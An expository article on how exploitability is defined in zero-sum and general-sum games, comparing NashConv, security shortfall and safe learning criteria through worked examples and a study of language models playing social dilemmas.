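# Defining exploitability for agents in general-sum games

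## Games, best responses and exploitability in zero-sum games

Exploitability is a game-theoretic measure of how badly a way of playing can fare against someone who has adapted to it. For two-player games in which one side wins exactly what the other loses, such as two-player poker, researchers agree on what exploitability means, and they can compute it exactly for some games. Most dealings between two parties are different. A buyer and a seller can both gain or both waste their time, and a party that does well has not necessarily taken anything from the other. For such dealings, there are several competing definitions of exploitability, which can give different results for the same agent. This matters for AI systems that act on people's behalf. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that each train a system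 to negotiate for them and then deploy it without coordinating with the other.

### Payoffs, policies and best responses

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every possible outcome. The payoff is a number that expresses how much the player values that outcome. All the games here have two players. The agent, player $i$, is the one whose exploitability we want to define. The other player, $j$, is called the partner, though it may be friendly, selfish or hostile. "Opponent" is the better word when the two players' interests are exactly opposed.

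A policy gives a probability for each action after each history a player can observe. A pure policy always picks the same action after a given history, while a mixed policy randomises. If both players move once and at the same time, there is no history to react to, so a mixed policy is just a list of probabilities, one for each action. We write $\pi$ for the agent's policy, $\sigma$ for the partner's, and $u_i(\pi,\sigma)$ and $u_j(\pi,\sigma)$ for the two players' average payoffs under those policies.

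Histories start to matter in a repeated game, where the same two players play the same basic game for several rounds and each sees the other's past moves. A policy can then reward or punish those moves. Tit-for-tat, the best-known example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

A best response to the agent's policy is a policy that maximizes the partner's expected payoff while the agent's policy stays fixed. There may be several best responses, but in a game with one simultaneous move, at least one is pure. This is because the expected payoff of a mixed policy is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its actions, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. We can therefore find a best-responding partner's expected payoff by checking each action in turn.

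Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. Many games have several equilibria.

The security value is the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. For each policy the agent might adopt, find the lowest payoff any partner could hold it to, then take the policy for which that lowest payoff is highest:

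$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,u_i(\pi,\sigma).$$

This calculation does not depend on the partner's payoffs. It covers every policy the partner could follow, including ones that would badly hurt both players.

A game is zero-sum if the two payoffs add up to zero at every outcome, so that $u_j=-u_i$. If they add up to some other fixed number, the game is constant-sum, which is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game with shifted payoffs. All other games are general-sum. Ratliff (2021) observes in *An Introduction to Learning in Games* that these tend to mix coordination with competition.

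### Why the zero-sum case has one answer

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define the exploitability of a policy in a two-player zero-sum game as the value of the game minus what the policy earns against a best-responding opponent. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) has a slightly different wording: how much worse the policy does against a best response than a Nash equilibrium policy would do. One could equally well count what the opponent gains, or how far the agent falls below what it could have guaranteed itself. That makes four descriptions:

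- partner gain, the opponent's payoff when it best-responds to the agent, minus the opponent's baseline payoff;
- own loss, the agent's baseline payoff minus its payoff when the opponent best-responds;
- security shortfall, the agent's security value minus the lowest payoff any opponent can hold its policy to;
- loss against equilibrium, which is own loss with the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium as the baseline.

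In a zero-sum game they all have the same value. The argument needs two facts, and it helps to track which one each step uses.

In a zero-sum game $u_j=-u_i$, so the opponent's best response, which maximises $u_j$, also minimises $u_i$. An opponent that maximises its own payoff therefore behaves exactly like one that tries to hurt the agent as much as possible. The agent's payoff against a best response is $m(\pi)=\min_\sigma u_i(\pi,\sigma)$, and the opponent's payoff is $-m(\pi)$.

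For any baseline whose payoffs also sum to zero, $b$ for the agent and $-b$ for the opponent, the opponent's gain is $-m(\pi)-(-b)=b-m(\pi)$. The agent's loss is also $b-m(\pi)$. This equality requires only that $u_j=-u_i$.

What remains is to fix $b$, and here the second fact comes in. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, holds for every finite two-player zero-sum game:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}u_i(\pi,\sigma)\;=\;\min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi}u_i(\pi,\sigma)\;=\;v.$$

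The left side is the agent's security value, and the right side is the lowest upper bound the opponent can impose on the agent's payoff. By the theorem, the two are equal, and their common value $v$ is the value of the game. Ratliff derives the theorem from linear programming duality. The agent's problem of maximizing its guaranteed payoff and the opponent's problem of minimizing the upper bound are dual linear programs, so they have the same optimal value. Solving them also gives $v$ in time polynomial in the number of actions.

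Take any Nash equilibrium of the game. The agent cannot be getting less than $v$ there, because it could switch to a policy that guarantees $v$, and at an equilibrium no switch helps. It cannot be getting more than $v$ either, because the opponent could then switch to the policy that caps the agent at $v$ and would profit from doing so. Hence every equilibrium pays the agent exactly $v$, however many equilibria there are. The equilibrium payoff and the security value are the same baseline, $b=v$, and all four descriptions reduce to

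$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)\;=\;v-\min_{\sigma}u_i(\pi,\sigma).$$

It is zero exactly when the agent's policy guarantees the value of the game, and it can never be negative.

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Playing each action with probability 1/3 guarantees an average score of 0, the value of the game, against any opponent. Suppose the agent instead plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The table gives the opponent's average score for each reply.

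| Opponent's reply | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The opponent's best response is paper, which raises its expected payoff from 0 to 0.25 and lowers the agent's from 0 to −0.25. The agent could have secured 0, so its policy has an exploitability of 0.25 per game. An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1 per game.

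Exploitability measures the worst case, and a given opponent may gain much less. For example, an opponent that always plays rock gains nothing from the agent's bias toward rock. Always playing paper exploits that bias, but it is a pure policy with an exploitability of 1, so the opponent can lose more in the worst case than the agent it is beating.

### Poker, and a score for pairs of policies

Exploitability took its present form largely in poker research. Researchers built programs to approximate an equilibrium in two-player Texas hold'em, and wanted to measure how far off the programs were without relying on tournament results. Computing an exact best response normally means visiting every state of the game. Limit hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes, has $9.17\times10^{17}$ states, and visiting them all at three billion a second would take ten years. Johanson and colleagues found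 shortcuts that made the calculation feasible and measured more than three dozen policies. Because they did not know the value of the game, they had the players swap seats and play again, which makes the value of the pair of games zero. Exploitability is then the average of what a best responder wins from the two seats. They also found that a less exploitable policy did not always do better in a tournament.

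A few years later, exploitability served as the standard for solving the game. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) set the threshold at one thousandth of a big blind, the game's unit of stakes, per hand in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. They imagined someone playing the perfect counter-strategy without a mistake, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Against a policy below the threshold, that person would still have about a one in twenty chance of finishing behind. No-limit hold'em is far too large for computing an exact best response, so researchers use lower bounds on exploitability, which they get from local search in the style of *DeepStack* (2017) or from a trained opponent, as in *Approximate exploitability* (2020).

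Exploitability as defined so far belongs to one policy. Much of the literature reports a related score that belongs to a combination of policies, one for each player. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call it NashConv and describe it as common in poker AI. It is the sum, over all players, of what each could gain by deviating alone:

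$$\text{NashConv}(\pi,\sigma)=\Big[\max_{\pi'}u_i(\pi',\sigma)-u_i(\pi,\sigma)\Big]+\Big[\max_{\sigma'}u_j(\pi,\sigma')-u_j(\pi,\sigma)\Big].$$

Neither bracket can be negative, and both are zero exactly when neither player can gain by deviating. NashConv is therefore zero at a Nash equilibrium and nowhere else.

In a zero-sum game the two subtracted terms cancel, since $u_i(\pi,\sigma)+u_j(\pi,\sigma)=0$. What the two policies earn against each other drops out. Abe and Kaneko (2021), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, rewrite the remainder as two shortfalls from the equilibrium payoff, one for each side:

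$$\text{NashConv}(\pi,\sigma)=\Big[v-\min_{\sigma'}u_i(\pi,\sigma')\Big]+\Big[\max_{\pi'}u_i(\pi',\sigma)-v\Big].$$

The first bracket is the exploitability of the agent's policy, and the second is the exploitability of the opponent's. So in the zero-sum case, NashConv adds no information to the two separate scores. This separation depends on the cancellation, and a low NashConv in a general-sum game supports much weaker conclusions about either player.

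Papers use "exploitability" for different quantities, so their published figures may not be comparable. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, use it for NashConv in games of any kind. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which documents a widely used software library for research on games, uses it only for two-player constant-sum games and divides NashConv by the number of players. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it means the largest single gain from deviating, and NashConv still means the sum of the gains. If both players in rock-paper-scissors use the policy that leans towards rock, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so the pair's exploitability is 0.5 by the first definition and 0.25 by the other two. If one of them instead plays all three actions with equal probability, the figures are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25.

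### Three general-sum games

Three small games will serve to compare the definitions once the payoffs no longer sum to zero.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each gets 1. Each player's security value is also 1, because a player who defects never gets less than 1, and a player whose opponent defects never gets more than 1.

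Over ten rounds, the players can choose from more interesting policies. The table shows total payoffs for three of them, with the agent's payoff listed first and the partner's second.

| Agent's policy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30, 30 | 0, 50 | 30, 30 |
| Always defect | 50, 0 | 10, 10 | 14, 9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30, 30 | 9, 14 | 30, 30 |

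Always-defect earns 14 against tit-for-tat because it gets 5 in the first round, before the retaliation starts, and 1 in each of the other nine. The best response to tit-for-tat, which is not in the table, cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. It earns 32 while tit-for-tat gets 27. If both players know which round is the last, the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every round. Both defect in round ten whatever has happened before, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the argument repeats back to the first round. Every equilibrium of the ten-round game leads to ten rounds of mutual defection and gives each player 10, which is again the security value. Two tit-for-tat players get 30 each, but they are not in equilibrium.

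In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. The asymmetric version used here comes from Stastny and colleagues. The agent is the row player. If both choose Bach (B), the agent gets 4 and the partner gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky (S), each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0.

Both meeting points are equilibria, since neither friend gains by switching to the other concert alone. In a third equilibrium, the agent plays B with probability 2/3 and the partner plays B with probability 1/3. The friends then miss each other with probability 5/9, and the average payoffs are only 4/3 for the agent and 2/3 for the partner. The agent's equilibrium payoff can therefore be 4, 2 or 4/3, whereas every equilibrium of a zero-sum game would give it the same payoff. The agent's security value is also 4/3, but to guarantee that much whether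 the partner picks B or S, it must play B with probability 1/3 instead of the 2/3 it uses in the mixed equilibrium.

The last game is a negotiation in which two sides can share 100 units if they agree on a division. Each side has a cost of 30 if they reach a deal, and both get zero if they don't. An agent that receives $x$ therefore nets $x-30$, and its partner nets $70-x$. The net payoffs from any agreement add up to 40, which is the surplus to divide. An even split nets each side 20. Any $x$ from 30 to 70 leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal.

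In the simplest procedure, both sides name their shares at the same moment, and the deal fails if the shares add up to more than 100. Every division of the surplus is an equilibrium, because asking for more makes the deal fail and asking for less gives up part of the surplus. The security value is 0, because an agent can always avoid a loss by asking for at least 30, but a partner who demands all 100 can prevent it from making a profit. The game is general-sum only because the deal can fail. As long as the two sides agree, each unit one side gains is a unit the other loses, much as in poker.

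If an agent always cooperates in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, its partner's best response is to defect throughout, which gives the partner 50 and the agent 0. Relative to mutual cooperation, which gives each player 30, the partner gains 20 and the agent loses 30. Relative to the equilibrium, which gives each player 10, the partner gains 40 and the agent loses 10. The partner's aim also matters. If an agent always plays B in Bach or Stravinsky, a partner maximizing its own payoff also plays B, and the agent gets 4, its highest possible payoff. A partner trying to harm the agent plays S instead, so the agent loses all 4 and the partner gives up the 1 it would have received. Against an agent that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, both partners would play paper, and the baseline is 0 by any reckoning. A definition for general-sum games therefore has to specify two things that zero-sum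 games already settle, the baseline for measuring losses or gains and the partner's objective.

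## Why a low NashConv does not show that an agent is robust or cooperative

Researchers now use "exploitability" to mean NashConv, or a close variant, in games of every kind. *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2022) uses NashConv itself. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) and *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) use the largest gain any one player could get by deviating, though Ganzfried notes that the term traditionally applied only to two-player zero-sum games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the average gain. All three measures are zero for the same strategy profiles and share the problems below.

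If a pair of policies has a NashConv of $\varepsilon$, it is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy. NashConv measures the players' incentives to leave that pair, and it is zero at every equilibrium, good or bad.

A low NashConv does not guarantee one player's safety. Lanier and colleagues model the defence of a computer network as a general-sum game, and write that no attacker can exploit the defender's equilibrium strategy by more than the equilibrium's exploitability. That is correct if "exploit" refers to the attacker's gain, but it puts no limit on the defender's loss. In the mixed equilibrium of Bach or Stravinsky, the agent plays B with probability 2/3, and the partner gets 2/3 on average from either concert. The partner can therefore switch to always playing S without lowering its own payoff.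 This halves the agent's average payoff, from 4/3 to 2/3, even though NashConv was zero. Similarly, an attacker that is indifferent between two targets may choose the one the defender values more.

### The score belongs to a pair of policies

Regrouping the terms of NashConv gives

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi,\sigma)=\max_{\pi'}u_i(\pi',\sigma)+\max_{\sigma'}u_j(\pi,\sigma')-\big[u_i(\pi,\sigma)+u_j(\pi,\sigma)\big].$$

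The first term depends only on the partner's policy and the second only on the agent's. The bracket is the two players' joint payoff, which depends on both policies. It is zero in a zero-sum game but usually nonzero in a general-sum game, so there is no way to say how much of the total is due to the agent.

An agent that always cooperates in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma can have a lower NashConv when its partner exploits it than when its partner cooperates. If both cooperate, each could gain 2 by defecting, so NashConv is 4. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 and could gain 1 by defecting too, while the partner could gain nothing by switching, so NashConv is 1.

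### Policies from different equilibria may not fit together

In a zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium policy secures the value of the game, so policies taken from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when paired. This need not hold in general-sum games. The table pairs each of the agent's three equilibrium policies in Bach or Stravinsky with each of the partner's. Each cell gives the agent's payoff, the partner's payoff and, in brackets, NashConv.

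| Agent's policy | Partner plays B | Partner plays S | Partner plays B with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4, 1 (0) | 0, 0 (3) | 4/3, 1/3 (2/3) |
| S | 0, 0 (6) | 2, 2 (0) | 4/3, 4/3 (2/3) |
| B with probability 2/3 | 8/3, 2/3 (4/3) | 2/3, 2/3 (4/3) | 4/3, 2/3 (0) |

NashConv is zero only on the diagonal, where both policies come from the same equilibrium. Suppose two companies train their agents separately, each using a simulated partner. One company's training ends at (B, B) and the other's at (S, S), and both report a NashConv of zero. If the first company's agent is then paired with the second company's partner policy, they go to different concerts and get nothing. Computing NashConv for this new pair would reveal the problem, but someone would need both policies before deployment. The companies could also prevent the problem by agreeing on an equilibrium in advance.

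### Stable play can pay badly

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the agent and the partner cooperate. Defecting instead of cooperating gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The agent could therefore gain $p(1+q)$ by always defecting, and the partner could gain $q(1+p)$. Adding these gives

$$\text{NashConv}=p+q+2pq.$$

Mutual cooperation has a NashConv of 4, and mutual defection has a NashConv of 0. Reducing either player's probability of cooperating lowers NashConv, so a training method that minimises it pushes both players towards defection.

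NashConv can distinguish between ways of cooperating. Over ten rounds, two unconditional cooperators earn the same as two tit-for-tat players, but their NashConv is 40, while the tit-for-tat pair's is 4. Each tit-for-tat player can gain only by defecting in the last round. But two players that always defect have a NashConv of 0 and earn only a third as much as either cooperative pair.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a practical example. It tested six language models in four social dilemmas, games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player has a reason not to. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game between an investor and a business, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers undercut each other's prices. Five of the models came out in 2025, and the sixth was the older GPT-4o. The researchers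 disguised the names of the games in the prompts and told each model to maximise its own points. They ran every combination of models three times in each game, under the ordinary rules and under rules meant to encourage cooperation, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

Under the ordinary rules, all the models except GPT-4o defected consistently, whether or not they reasoned before answering. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, the average payoff was 0.072. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection paid 1 and mutual cooperation 2, the average was 1.097. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and averaged only 0.722 in the prisoner's dilemma, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by defecting. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population whose users gradually moved to the better-performing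 models, and the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 1.000.

*CoopEval* does not report NashConv, but universal defection is the only equilibrium in each of its four games, so models that always defect would have a NashConv of zero. Two cooperators in its prisoner's dilemma would have a NashConv of 2 but earn twice as much as two defectors. The defecting models correctly followed their instructions to maximise their own points in a game with no future rounds, but they gained almost none of the benefits of cooperation.

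The researchers then changed the rules so that cooperation was also an equilibrium. The average rose to 0.587 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.695 when they could delegate their moves to a mediator, and 0.801 when they could sign contracts that moved payoffs between them. Showing players the past behaviour of changing partners helped less. The average was 0.321 when players saw only their partners' history, and 0.227 when they also saw the history of those partners' own past partners. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all these rules.

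In *CoopEval*'s version of the repeated game, play continues after each round with probability 0.8, so a game lasts five rounds on average. If both players cooperate until somebody defects, and defect from then on, each expects to earn 10. A player that defects in the first round expects only 7, from 3 in that round and 1 in each of the four further rounds it can expect. Neither player has a reason to defect, so the pair has a NashConv of zero. Two players that always defect also have a NashConv of zero, but each expects to earn only 5.

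Even agents with shared interests may not reach the better equilibrium. *CoopEval* also included a stag hunt, in which both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hares is safer if the other player might not join in. Without any change to the rules, the models averaged 3.67 points, compared with 5 for a joint stag hunt. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag. Hunting hares is also an equilibrium when both players do it, so NashConv is zero whether they both hunt hares or both hunt the stag.

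### One side can take the whole surplus

The prisoner's dilemma has one outcome that is better for both players than its equilibrium, whereas agreements in the negotiation over 100 units differ only in how they divide the surplus. Suppose the partner proposes a division that the agent can only accept or reject, and the agent accepts any offer that does not leave it with a loss. The partner offers 30, which just covers the agent's cost, and keeps the whole surplus. NashConv is zero because neither player can gain by deviating. The agent would also net zero by rejecting the offer, and it would refuse if the partner asked for more.

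If the partner offers this agent an even split, each side nets 20. NashConv rises to 20, because the partner could have taken the agent's half too. An even split can score zero only with a different agent that rejects any offer netting it less than 20. NashConv is therefore the same for an agent that holds out for half and one that accepts an offer that nets it nothing, provided that each faces a partner that best responds to its policy.

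A stricter definition of equilibrium does not solve this. Game theorists often discard equilibria that depend on threats a player would not want to carry out, such as rejecting a net gain of 10 and getting 0 instead. Without that threat, the even split is no longer an equilibrium, and the agent ends up with nothing, or at most the smallest unit into which the two sides can divide the total.

### Small scores and correlated play

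A NashConv close to zero does not even show that an equilibrium is nearby. Suppose two tit-for-tat players play the prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 rounds, and both know when it will end. NashConv for the whole game is still 4, as it was over ten rounds, so it is only 0.004 per round. Yet the players are far from any equilibrium in both behaviour and payoffs, because they always cooperate and get 3 per round, while every equilibrium leads to constant defection and gives each player 1 per round. In a zero-sum game the payoffs could not differ like this, because a pair with a NashConv of $\varepsilon$ must give the agent a payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the value of the game.

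Some of the difficulties come from requiring the players to randomise independently. A coarse correlated equilibrium drops that requirement. It is a probability distribution over pairs of actions such that neither player would gain by committing beforehand to a fixed action while the other kept following the distribution. The corresponding gap is the sum of what the players could gain by such commitments. In Bach or Stravinsky, the friends could toss one coin to decide which concert they both attend. The agent would average 3 and the partner 1.5, and the gap would be zero, because a friend who committed to one concert would end up there alone half the time.

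This makes equilibrium easier to reach. Ganzfried notes that in games with more than two players, counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard algorithm for solving poker, converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium but is not guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium. But the gap is a property of the joint distribution, and the agents need a shared signal to follow that distribution. If each friend tosses a separate coin, their average payoffs fall to 1.5 and 0.75. When two agents randomise independently in a one-shot game, the gap equals NashConv.

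The welfare problem also remains under coarse correlated equilibrium. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player that ever cooperates would do better by committing to defection, so mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues exclude correlated recommendations from their list of cooperation mechanisms. The lopsided division of the 100 units is still an equilibrium too, since every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

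### What NashConv is good for

NashConv is a sound way to check whether an algorithm has found an equilibrium, and several methods minimise it directly. Goktas and Greenwald treat the task as a contest in which one side looks for the most profitable deviations and the other adjusts the policies to make them less profitable. They prove that their method reaches an equilibrium in some classes of game, including two-player zero-sum games. In a broader class they can guarantee only a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer help but NashConv may still be above zero.

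The hard part is finding the best deviations. Martin and Sandholm train a neural network to propose them, or keep a set of candidate replies for each player and use the most profitable one. Both methods can miss a better reply, which makes the measured score too low. Ganzfried computes exact best responses in a three-player poker game with five cards. He knows of no exact equilibrium algorithm that can solve this game. Minimising the sum of the players' gains reduced the largest gain to 0.0016, while minimising the largest gain directly reduced it only to 0.0236, because that function is less smooth and harder to minimise.

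In the network-defence games of Lanier and colleagues, estimating each payoff takes many simulator runs. They prove that a player's possible gain from deviating depends only on payoff errors against policies the other side uses, so their method simulates the payoffs most likely to matter and predicts the rest. In three synthetic general-sum games, the resulting bounds on exploitability were four to six times tighter than the standard bound. These bounds are useful evidence that the solver has converged, but they do not show whether the equilibrium it found is a good one.

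Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, use exploitability more narrowly. They report it for Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice, and interpret low values as worst-case robustness, which is justified because these are two-player zero-sum games. Across more than 400 games, some of them general-sum, they rank algorithms by how they perform against each other.

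NashConv can also help an organisation that deploys a group of agents together. A low score means that no user can gain much by replacing only their own agent, so the arrangement should be stable against individual changes, but it may not be stable if several users change agents together. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, two defectors have a NashConv of zero, but each gains 2 if both switch to cooperation.

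## Shortfall from the payoff an agent can guarantee itself

NashConv needs two policies, so nobody can compute it for an agent whose partner is still unknown. Security shortfall needs only the agent's policy and the agent's own payoffs. It compares the most the agent could have guaranteed itself with what its actual policy guarantees:

$$\text{shortfall}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\min_{\sigma}u_i(\pi',\sigma)-\min_{\sigma}u_i(\pi,\sigma).$$

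The first term is the security value. In a zero-sum game, the shortfall is the same as exploitability. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), for example, applies the formula to competing robots after proving that their contest is zero-sum. The formula applies unchanged to general-sum games, but there a partner that minimizes the agent's payoff may be acting against its own interest.

### Computing the shortfall

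If both players move once, a linear program gives the security value. The unknowns are the agent's probabilities $\pi(a)$ and the guaranteed payoff $w$:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & w\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a \pi(a)\,u_i(a,b)\ge w\quad\text{for every partner action } b,\\ & \sum_a\pi(a)=1,\quad \pi(a)\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

The program needs no separate constraints for mixed partner policies, since they only average over the partner's actions. In effect, it solves a zero-sum game in which the partner's only aim is to lower the agent's payoff.

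In Bach or Stravinsky, let $p$ be the probability that the agent plays B. The agent's average payoff is $4p$ if the partner plays B and $2(1-p)$ if the partner plays S. The lower of these two payoffs is highest when they are equal, at $p=1/3$, where both are 4/3.

| Agent's probability of B | Payoff if partner plays B | Payoff if partner plays S | Guaranteed payoff | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
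| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4/3 |
| 1/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 |

The agent's three equilibrium policies, which play B with probability 0, 2/3 and 1, all have a shortfall. The only policy without a shortfall is not part of any equilibrium. An agent that always plays B has a shortfall of 4/3, but the partner can hold the agent's payoff to 0 only by giving up its own payoff of 1.

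In a repeated game, the agent can guarantee itself the one-round security value in every round by repeating its one-round security policy, and a partner can hold it to that value every time. The security value of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma is therefore ten times the one-round value, or 10. Finding the lowest payoff of a given policy is harder because the partner can plan ahead. But once we fix the agent's policy, the partner faces an ordinary planning problem. We can solve it backwards from the last round, finding the partner's move after each history that minimizes the agent's remaining payoff.

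Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 9. To make tit-for-tat score 0 a second time, the partner would first have to cooperate, and tit-for-tat would score 5 in that round. No partner can therefore force a lower total, and tit-for-tat has a shortfall of 1 however many rounds there are. An agent that always cooperates can score 0 in every round, so its shortfall is 10 and grows by 1 with every extra round. An agent that always defects has no shortfall.

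Results from play give a lower bound on the shortfall, because an agent's worst-case payoff cannot exceed its average against the partners it met. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o averaged 0.722 and the security value was 1, so its shortfall was at least 0.278, ignoring sampling error.

### Several partners

With several partners, the linear program needs a constraint for every combination of their actions, so ten partners with two actions each require 1,024 constraints. In *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) make the most pessimistic assumption about such a group, that its members can randomise jointly, as if one player controlled them all.

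Joint randomisation matters when the partners have to punish an agent whose move they cannot predict. In a simple example, an agent picks one of two doors and gets 0 if two guards are both behind it, and 1 otherwise. By picking at random, the agent guarantees itself an average of at least 1/2. The guards can hold any agent to that average by tossing one coin to choose a door and both standing behind it. If they toss separate coins instead, both are behind the chosen door only a quarter of the time, so the agent averages 3/4, and no other way of randomising separately would hold every agent to less.

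The security value is 1/2 in both cases, because the formula lets the guards choose their doors knowing the agent's probabilities. With separate coins, however, the agent can expect more than this from guards who don't know those probabilities. In *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2011) therefore assume that the partners can communicate secretly, which lets them treat the partners as one player. They cite a result by Borgs and colleagues that, without secret communication, computing the group's harshest punishment is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

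### Safety as a requirement on learning algorithms

A learning algorithm changes its policy as it plays, and a clever partner can lead it into bad habits. Researchers in multi-agent learning therefore wanted a guarantee that would hold even against partners the algorithm could not understand. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from a 1995 condition by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, under which a learning rule must guarantee at least the minimax payoff of the game, their name for the security value. Powers and Shoham's own version has three conditions for two-player repeated games:

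- Safety: against any opponent, the average payoff is at least $V_{\text{security}}-\varepsilon$.
- Targeted optimality: against an opponent from a chosen set, the average payoff is at least $V_{BR}-\varepsilon$, where $V_{BR}$ is the value of a best response to that opponent.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, the average payoff is at least $V_{\text{selfPlay}}-\varepsilon$. Here $V_{\text{selfPlay}}$ is the player's lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.

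For any positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, each condition must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ once enough rounds have been played. The number of rounds needed may grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of outcomes and the range of payoffs.

Because Safety concerns a long-run average, an agent can satisfy it despite a one-time loss. Tit-for-tat's shortfall of 1 averages 0.01 per round over 100 rounds, whereas an unconditional cooperator falls short by 1 per round. Powers and Shoham's algorithm uses this leeway to try more ambitious policies. It tracks its average payoff and switches to the maximin policy whenever that average drops too far below the security value.

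Crandall and Goodrich (2005), in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games*, have a similar "security property": an agent should not learn strategies whose average expected payoff is below its minimax value. In their 2011 paper they write it as

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_i^{\,s}\;\ge\; v_i^{MM},$$

where $r_i^{\,s}$ is the agent's payoff in round $s$ and $v_i^{MM}$ is its security value. The inequality must hold in every game and against every partner. They prove that their learning algorithm, M-Qubed, satisfies it. They also point out that an agent could satisfy it trivially by playing its maximin policy forever, and that this might be irrational, since the agent could often expect much more.

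The game of Chicken shows how weak these conditions are. In Powers and Shoham's version, two players each dare or yield. Each gets 0 if both dare and 2 if both yield. If only one dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Always yielding guarantees 1, and no policy guarantees more. As Powers and colleagues observe, a partner that knows the agent must get at least its security value should always dare. The partner then gets 4 and the agent gets 1, so the agent has no shortfall.

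Powers and Shoham found something similar when they tested their algorithm on many kinds of repeated game. It did better than its rivals against every opponent except itself. When the algorithm was the opponent, a fixed policy called BullyMixed, chosen to profit from partners that best-respond, did better because the algorithm always yielded to it.

### Using the shortfall as a budget

An agent that wants to profit from an opponent's habits has to leave its safest policy, and the shortfall limits how much it can lose by doing so. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a policy $\varepsilon$-safe if its expected payoff is at least $r^*-\varepsilon$ whatever the other players do, where $r^*$ is the security value. A policy's shortfall is thus the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which it is $\varepsilon$-safe. In each round, their algorithm chooses the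 $\varepsilon$-safe policy that does best against its model of the opponent, then updates the budget:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+f(t+1)+\big[V_t-r^*\big].$$

Here $V_t$ is the policy's expected payoff against the action the opponent actually took. The budget grows with winnings and falls with losses. The term $f$ is a small extra allowance that fades over time, so the long-run average still reaches at least $r^*$. In rock-paper-scissors, McCracken and Bowling's choice of allowance is $1/t$, which limits the expected loss over 1,000 games to about 7.5 points.

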